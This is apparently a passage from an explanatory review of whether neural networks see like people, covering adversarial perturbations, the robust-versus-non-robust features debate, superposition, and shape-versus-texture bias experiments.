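These measurements come from a simple task with budgets of up to 40% of the brightness range, whereas robust ImageNet networks train at 4/255, or about 1.6%. The trade-off may be much weaker for ImageNet networks, although digit networks trained at budgets below 10% still did worse than undefended ones on the altered digits. The result also seems to clash with the benefit of adversarial training for metamers. Tramèr and colleagues address a similar tension in earlier work by noting that they tested final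 answers to limited changes, not whether internal responses match. Adversarial training can make a network's internal features more recognisable to people while also keeping its answer the same when an image crosses a category boundary that people see.

### People's boundaries also differ

People don't all draw category boundaries in the same place, so "the human boundary" is a simplification. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, the researchers generated handwritten digits near a network's boundary between two classes, such as 3 and 7. Some images led one classifier to rate both digits equally likely, and others led two classifiers to give different answers. The researchers used an image generator to keep the images looking like handwriting. In all, 246 people labelled nearly 20,000 images, choosing any digit from 0 to 9.

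For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of people's answers were one of the two intended digits, so the networks' boundaries were at least roughly in the right region. But the networks were poor at predicting which images would divide people. For one standard network, the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08.

After further training on people's answers, that correlation rose to 0.74, and the networks predicted individual answers about 20 percentage points more accurately. Additional training on one person's answers added about five points and helped for 241 of the 246 people. The researchers then used networks tuned to two different people to generate images meant to make those two disagree. This worked better than a random baseline, so at least some of the variation reflects stable differences between people rather than careless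 answers.

This is encouraging because it shows that training on images near the boundary can move a network's boundaries towards people's. However, the test images came from the same kind of search as the training images, so a new search aimed at the tuned networks might find disagreements elsewhere, as the search by Reznik and colleagues did for all four robust networks.

### Sentences that divide language models

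The same approach works for text, where ordinary adversarial perturbations are hard to define because a reader notices any changed word. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for pairs of eight-word sentences where two language models disagreed about which sentence was more probable. They asked 100 people which sentence in a pair they would be more likely to come across. They tested nine models, ranging from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots.

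On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, all nine models, even the one based on word-pair counts, predicted people's choices about equally well. On controversial pairs, which the researchers made by replacing words, the weakest models predicted people's choices far less than 50% of the time, and GPT-2 did best.

GPT-2 still made striking errors, such as giving "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times the probability of "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence. For each of the nine models, Golan and colleagues could corrupt a natural sentence without making it less probable under the model, and people then preferred the original.

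Some of the other disagreements are less clearly model errors. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to a sentence about what causes rust, while all ten people chose the sentence about rust. Both sentences came from Reddit, and Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games. The model may have had more information about what people write online. A disagreement over how common a sentence is can reflect different experience rather than a different grasp of language.

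GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its errors are weak evidence about current systems. Golan and colleagues thought that better word prediction might close the gap. The more lasting result is that word-pair counts did well on random sentences. A table of word pairs doesn't understand a sentence in anything like the way a person does, yet a test on ordinary sentences couldn't distinguish it from models that come much closer.

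## Why do networks respond to patterns that people overlook?

Many of the patterns that people overlook help predict what a photograph shows, and ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that does, whether or not people can see it. But some perturbations exploit only the quirks of one network. Two further explanations concern the network rather than the photographs. Networks may store more features than they have room to keep separate, so the features interfere with each other. A network may also classify so many images as cats that almost any picture is close to one of them. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for whether a network's concepts are alien.

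### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case that the patterns are useful. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to average zero over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

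average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

average of [the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but an attacker can reverse its relationship with the label.

Suppose two classes of picture differ in two independent measurements, *v*, which people can see, and *u*, which is too faint to see. *v* averages 0.5 in the first class and −0.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. *u* averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both follow a bell curve, *v* alone classifies 84% of pictures correctly and *u* alone classifies 98%. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its squared standard deviation, which gives *u* a weight of 400 and *v* a weight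 of 2. A typical picture from the first class then scores 400 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. An attacker can reduce that score to zero by lowering *u* by 0.0125, whereas changing *v* alone would require lowering it by 2.5.

Using *u* adds about 15 points to this classifier's accuracy, so it isn't a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this case and showed that adversarial training makes the classifier treat faint measurements as noisier than they are, so it relies on them less.

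### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, such as one of a ship, they altered an unrelated picture until the last internal layer of a robust network responded to it almost as it did to the ship. They labelled the altered picture "ship". Any feature that the robust network does not use still comes from the unrelated picture, so on average it no longer predicts the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

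| How the network learned | Accuracy on clean pictures | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures made with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

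Changing only the training pictures made normally trained networks somewhat robust, though much less robust than adversarial training makes them. Their vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training pictures contain.

Their other experiment tested non-robust features on their own. They perturbed each training picture until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the picture to match. Perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. To a person, every picture in the new set looks mislabeled. Yet when the wrong labels were random, a new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

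A stricter version of the experiment relabelled every picture as the next class on the list, so every picture labelled "cat" visibly showed a bird. A network that learned from what people can see would call birds cats and do worse than chance on the test. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of cats. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, networks scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

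A discussion of these results in the journal *Distill* showed that the fixed rule is the better test. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that an attack can also add faint traces of features that people do see. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set, so these traces explain part of that result. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance.

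Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without perturbing any pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, then trained a new one on the 18,768 training pictures that the first got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace's explanation is that a network's errors carry information about it, so a second network can partly copy the first by learning from them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that copying occurs but argued that it supports their view. If a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network can pick up that association, but it will only help on the test if real frogs do tend to have green backgrounds. This argument seems right. Wallace's result shows that networks can learn from wrong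 labels without invisible features, but it doesn't provide another explanation for the fixed-rule network's score of 43.7%.

### Perturbations that exploit no useful feature

An attacker can also fool a network without using any feature that works on real photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this by looking for perturbations that fool one network, f, but leave ten others trained on the same task with the right answer. The search minimised:

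L(f, x + δ, wrong label) + the average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, right label) over the ten other networks

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations instead of ordinary ones, the new network scored 2.5% on the normal test. It had learned from the visible content rather than the perturbations, so it classified birds as cats.

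Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to exploit. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes that took each pixel 90% of the way to grey. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 1% of that distance. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised anything.

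Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that useful features explain every adversarial perturbation. They argued that fixing such bugs would not remove the vulnerability, because useful non-robust features would remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this and strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since removing one also removed the other. Ilyas and colleagues had already found a similar link across five architectures. Those that learned most from the fixed-rule set were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the network used to build that set.

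A remaining weakness is the definition of a non-robust feature, which Nakkiran considers vacuous. One can take a robust feature, such as an animal's outline, and add a term that is zero on every natural photograph but changes wildly on other images. The sum is as useful as the outline, but a small change to the image can reverse it, so it counts as a non-robust feature even though photographs contain no faint pattern for it to detect. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases. But they note that an attack on such a feature would change only the meaningless term, and a network trained on the resulting images would then fail the normal test, which theirs did not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls perturbations that don't directly use features of the data "adversarial bugs".

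The distinction matters for the experiments with people. Veerabadran and colleagues optimised their perturbations against six networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks use, whereas Nakkiran's method removes those patterns. If people lean towards the target class because they weakly register useful features, Nakkiran's perturbations should not affect them. These bugs are also poor evidence of alien concepts, because if a second network with the same architecture and training data doesn't respond to a perturbation, the first network's response is an accident of its training.

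### Are the features useful for anything else?

Useful non-robust features are better evidence for the alien reading, because they are patterns in real photographs that networks use and people mostly don't. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features help with anything besides predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on each with four objectives. One was ordinary labelling, and the other three used no labels: recognising two altered copies of a picture as the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training with the same objective on natural pictures.

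On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every objective. The non-robust set did well with labels but fell to 31% under its worst objective. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

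The results for filling in patches and removing noise are less surprising given that both objectives reward a network for predicting pixel values. A pattern that changes each value by two brightness steps contributes almost nothing to that, so its failure to help with those tasks doesn't show that it is absent from photographs. Still, the difference between objectives makes the contrast between people and machines less sharp. People don't learn to see mainly from labelled pictures, so they may miss these patterns for the same reason that a network with a different objective does.

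Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on robust pictures makes networks robust. Ordinary training on such pictures still gave 18.9% accuracy under a stronger attack with the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.9%. But when they trained a network to match altered copies instead of predicting labels, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 was only 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the pictures therefore does not make every kind of training robust.

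Some non-robust features may be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A few pixels of whisker can be highly predictive but still easy for an attacker to alter. The network and a person would then be using the same part of the cat, but the network would be giving it far too much weight.

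### Too many features in too little space

The superposition account attributes the problem to how a network stores features rather than to which features it uses. The state of an internal layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often model a feature such as "whiskers" as a direction in that space, and the state as the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by its strength. A layer with 500 dimensions can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network represents more than 500 features by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

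If a network reads feature j by measuring how far the state extends along its direction vⱼ, it gets:

reading of j = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here, a is a feature's strength, and the second term is interference. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each, some positively and some negatively. A photograph that fully activates ten of them typically shifts the reading for feature j by about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16, which the network can learn to ignore. But an attacker who changes all 400 by 0.05, each in the direction that helps, shifts the reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the network treats the feature as fully present. Small, coordinated pixel changes add up in the same way in a linear classifier.

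*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks pack more features together when each feature is rarely active, so the researchers could control the packing by changing how often features were active. More packing generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing.

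The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet control superposition there. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of features and try to reconstruct a layer's state from a few of them at a time. These worked better on robust versions of ResNet-18 than on the ordinary one, which they took as a sign of less superposition. However, a robust network may represent less fine detail, which would also make its states easier to reconstruct. They also found that a repeated gradient attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by changing many features slightly at once, but a one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

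Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more precise predictions. In their small networks, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. This lets them check whether a perturbation has really changed the correct answer. The network compresses the input through a matrix W and gives each class c a direction w_c. The best way to turn class j into class k is:

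δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes unrelated to j or k. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the class directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

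The theory could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input values were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made the values occur together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Networks trained on similar data can therefore share vulnerabilities even if no faint pattern in the data predicts the label.

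The explanation is weaker for ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced them to represent the ten classes in two dimensions. The overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". But with ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16. Interference in the last layer can make a network vulnerable, but it explains little about attacks when that layer has enough dimensions for its classes. Interference in earlier layers may still matter.

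Networks may also mix features less than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce. They used this finding to develop a method for tracing circuits, the groups of neurons that work together on a task.

This finding doesn't rule out interference, because features can overlap in places other than the neurons. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the 1,000 class directions can't all be at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions. The finding also concerns language models, whereas nearly all the evidence on adversarial perturbations in this dispute comes from images.

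If superposition is a major cause, adversarial perturbations are weaker evidence of alien concepts than they seem. A network could have the same features as people, such as fur, whiskers and wheels, and still confuse them because their representations overlap. The perturbation would look like static because it makes small changes to hundreds of unrelated features. People could still be slightly more likely to choose the target class, because the best attack in Stevinson and colleagues' formula also adds evidence for the target itself.

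### Why high dimension can put every image near every class

Salvatore and colleagues start from the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They found the same mismatch in a standard CIFAR-10 network as in CLIP, discussed in the first section. The CIFAR-10 network's set for a typical class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for photographs of that class, depending on the method.

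To sample the network's set, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They then measured how the samples varied in each direction. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, the effective number of dimensions is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

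The link to adversarial perturbations comes from a calculation about distance. For two random images with every value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference in each value averages 1/6, so the squared distance between the images averages D/6, where D is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average is 512. If a flat sheet that extends a long way in d directions replaces one of the images, moving along the sheet can remove all the difference in those directions, and only the other D − d contribute to the distance. The squared distance averages about 509 for a 20-dimensional sheet but only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

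Real sets don't extend forever, so Salvatore and colleagues used an ellipsoid with a typical radius R:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + [the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R]²

The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. In their example, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

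A set's size matters as much as its dimension in this formula. A ball of radius 1 also has all 3,072 dimensions, but the average squared distance to it is still about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while the ordinary network tested by Ilyas and colleagues failed on every picture when perturbations were limited to 0.5. The simplified model therefore explains why large, high-dimensional sets are closer than one might expect, but not why such tiny perturbations are enough to fool a network.

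Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and a random image had to change more to enter them. Even in the most robust networks, the sets still had about 250 effective dimensions. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples all looked like static. In one with 71%, a few samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the fewest dimensions (80 to 140). Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

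These correlations are less independent than they look. Random static varies in every direction, so samples made from it will still vary in nearly every direction if a network accepts them after a tiny change, and in fewer directions if it requires a large, structured one. The measured dimension therefore partly depends on how far each image had to move, which is also what the distance measures and is closely related to robust accuracy. If the starting images were photographs instead, an ordinary network's samples would have about as few effective dimensions as the photographs themselves, because the perturbations would add little variation. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from photographs and from static are strongly correlated across networks, but that doesn't show how many dimensions the set has.

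### Are photographs a fair stand-in for a human concept?

Natural photographs leave out many images in which people would still see a cat, such as drawings, strangely coloured pictures and grainy images. If people still see a cat after any sufficiently small change to a photograph, the set of images they call a cat extends at least a little in all 3,072 directions. So the human set has full dimension too, yet small perturbations rarely change what people see. A network therefore doesn't need a low-dimensional concept in the strict sense to be robust.

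The effective dimension is harder to raise. Suppose that pixel values in cat photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and the photographs have an effective dimension of 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, raises the effective dimension only to about 13. Including grainy photographs therefore still leaves it far below 3,060. Drawings and unusual colours would add more, but how much is unknown because nobody has sampled the human set the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks' sets.

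The networks' sets also differ from collections of photographs for a reason unrelated to grain. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and caption, as CLIP measures it, but a real photograph with a simple caption typically scores about 0.3. Most photographs of bedrooms would therefore score too low to be in CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom".

They also ran the test with a caption of random letters. The resulting set had about as many dimensions as the one for bedrooms, and its images also looked like noise. CLIP clearly accepts images that no person would. But we can learn little about its concept of a bedroom from the number of dimensions, because a meaningless caption gives almost the same number.

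## Do models recognise objects by texture where people use shape?

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people nearly always name the shape, while the standard networks of the late 2010s mostly named the texture. Many researchers took this to be the main difference between human and machine vision. Texture also seemed a possible example of the useful patterns that networks detect and people overlook. Later tests support the narrower claim that networks do use shape, but often only the shape of small parts, and that many networks are barely affected by how those parts fit together.

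### Shapes with the wrong surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of other objects. One image showed a teapot with a golf ball's dimples, and another showed a camel with a zebra's stripes. People named the shapes easily. VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, gave the shape as its first answer for five images, the texture for four, and something else for the other 31. For example, it classified an aeroplane filled with otter fur as a hatchet. On average, it ranked the correct shape 209th out of 1,000 classes.

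The network did respond to some shapes, giving the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may explain the difference. Texture is a better guide to animals than to furniture, because a leopard's fur hardly varies while sofas come in many patterns.

VGG-19's first answer was also wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the drawings, probably because thin black lines on white look like writing on paper. A weakness of such tests is that outlines and silhouettes look unlike anything in the training photographs, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone.

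Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images that look more like photographs. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. It relies on the filters of a convolutional network. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the full list of responses records what is where, and style transfer treats this as the picture's content. For the style, it uses the Gram matrix:

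G_ij = the sum over all positions k of F_ik · F_jk

Each entry measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places. If a "brown" filter and a "stripe" filter both respond with strength 1 at one position, they add 1 to their entry, wherever that position is. If they respond at different positions, they add nothing. The matrix therefore records that brown stripes are present but not where they are. Style transfer then looks for an image x that minimises:

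α · [difference in content between x and the shape picture] + β · [difference in Gram matrices between x and the texture picture]

The weights α and β set the balance between shape and texture. Combining a picture of a cat for shape with a picture of elephant skin for texture produces a cat covered in grey wrinkles.

The standard set of these cue-conflict images has 1,280 images from 16 categories. Researchers count the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t), and calculate:

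shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials, according to the summary in Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Geirhos and colleagues then sharply increased networks' shape bias by training them on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label.

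Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the original preference for texture to another detail of training, the random crops of photographs that networks usually learn from. They found that this cropping increases texture bias. Crops often cut off part of the object, which makes its outline less useful for recognising it.

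### What the shape-bias score hides

The shape bias score ignores every answer that matches neither shape nor texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% of its answers correct by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%. A model with 80% and 20% gets the same score, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. By the same formula, VGG-19 has a shape bias of 56% in the silhouette test, based on five shape answers and four texture answers, even though most of its answers matched neither cue.

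Kim and colleagues gradually degraded several ResNets by reducing their numerical precision from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias rose. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has become more like people.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the network may give. ImageNet networks learn to choose among 1,000 classes, but cue-conflict tests usually compare only a short list. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all the classes, and 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the short list. Those averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the short list, for the same networks and images.

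Style transfer doesn't cleanly separate the two cues either. A Gram matrix discards the position of each filter response, but a filter can cover an area large enough to contain an eye or a numeral on a clock face, so small shapes remain in the "texture". Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they compared networks' accuracy on cue-conflict images with their accuracy on shape-only images (plain edges and silhouettes). Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edges but not on silhouettes, so it mostly reflected local shape. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the shape-only images.

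People often can't identify the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. If all 16 answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer about a third of the time. If someone can recognise only the shape in an image, choosing the shape is weak evidence that they prefer shape to texture.

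*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections to the original experiment. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the images give a network more texture than shape to respond to. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape. Doshi and colleagues have evidence for the first objection. When they tested 86 networks on versions of the images with the background texture removed, shape bias rose substantially. The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised pictures, although the networks had not changed.

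### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead removed a single cue from photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. They showed 20 people 50 pictures from each of 16 categories, displaying each picture for 200 milliseconds and following it with a noise pattern. Twelve networks classified the same pictures.

The researchers disrupted a picture's overall arrangement by cutting it into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller shapes. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

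| Who classified the pictures | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (attention-based) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
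| CLIP (attention-based, trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, but nearly three quarters when the 6-by-6 shuffle broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

Those two losses are not entirely comparable because the treatments differed in strength. The researchers measured that smoothing with nearly the same settings left about 52% of a picture's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have caused a larger loss.

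The shuffled pictures are better evidence on their own. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied mostly on texture should have performed well, but the basic ResNet-50 did not. However, shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these may cause errors unrelated to the missing shape.

The human results also fit poorly with a simple contrast between shape and texture. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, so they don't need an object's complete outline to recognise it in a photograph. After the 6-by-6 shuffle, which left mostly texture and fragments of shape, they still did far better than the basic ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the pictures with high confidence, so if anything the selection should have favoured that network.

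The features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and medical images. Smoothing the texture hurt accuracy most on satellite images, where fields and residential areas differ in their surface patterns. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets.

Kim and colleagues proposed a test that shows shape and texture separately. It uses the shapes of ten kinds of object, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures of ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. A model scores 1 for an image if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The researchers average these scores separately for shape and texture. On this test, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% in the cue-conflict test.

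The new test gives a better idea of how well a model recognises each cue, but it doesn't replace the old one. It can't show which cue a model follows when the two conflict, because none of its images contain conflicting cues. The researchers also chose categories with especially recognisable shapes or textures, and a different choice could raise or lower the 49%.

### The same parts in a different arrangement

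The tests so far mostly don't distinguish between local shape, such as the outline of a cat's ear, and the overall shape of the cat. Baker and colleagues separated the two in their last experiment. When they disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

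In a simpler manipulation, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing* reports that these "Frankensteins" confused people but not networks. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

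They designed a stricter test with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To make each pair, they used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator estimated what to remove to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and the second more like an elephant. It then applied both estimates to the shared pieces, which gradually came to suit both animals.

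A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that relied only on which pieces were present would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would never get a pair right.

The 86 models' scores on the 72 pairs ranged from close to zero to nearly human. ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right. ViT-B/16, an attention-based network trained on labelled photographs, got 23.6%. SigLIP, a version of the same architecture trained to match pictures with captions, got 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). So a model's accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of whether it registers the arrangement of parts.

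A model might get the anagram pairs right using only the seams, where rearranging the pieces creates new local patterns. To check this, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each respond to an area at most 33 pixels wide. These networks classify 41% to 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but they got only 1.4% to 5.5% of the anagram pairs right, so the seams alone do not help much.

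The researchers also interfered with DINOv2, an attention-based network trained without labels that had got 61.1% of the pairs right. Its score collapsed when they let each patch in a middle layer draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked only those nearby patches. DINOv2 must therefore combine information from across the picture to recognise the animals.

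The models' internal responses support this. In the late layers of EVA-CLIP, another high scorer, two wolves made from different pieces produced more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces continued to produce the more similar responses through to the last layer.

Shape may not explain the whole gap between models. The generator produced the anagrams as paintings on a grey background, and models trained on huge collections of web images have probably seen many more paintings than models trained only on ImageNet. This could have raised the scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 even if they were no better at recognising arrangement. Anagrams in a photographic style would help to settle the question.

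### Silhouettes, shading and broken outlines

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) investigated another possible artefact. Filling a silhouette with a new texture removes the shading that shows an object's depth, so networks may have done badly because part of the shape was missing. The researchers took 100 digital 3D models from ten categories, viewed each from 12 angles, and rendered every view in 100 different textures. They made one set of 120,000 images with shading and another without.

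Without shading, five networks named the shape correctly for 35% of images and the texture for 27%. With shading, they named the shape for 46% and the texture for 19%. People named the shape correctly for 87% of images without shading and 92% with it. The lack of depth cues had therefore exaggerated the difference between people and networks, but a large gap remained.

The researchers told people which cue to judge, whereas the networks classified each image without such an instruction. Cutler and colleagues reply that this difference can't explain the gap, because the networks would have reached only about 61% even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer. The gap would nearly disappear if measured by the shape-bias ratio. Without shading, people got 56% of the textures right when asked for them, so the ratio is 61% for people and 56% for the networks.

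People and networks also differed in when shading helped them most. It helped people only when they saw an object from an unfamiliar angle, raising their accuracy from 85% to 94%. From familiar angles, they were 95% accurate with or without it. The networks gained more from shading at familiar angles (12 points) than at unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while for networks it is one more surface pattern that makes the image resemble their training photographs.

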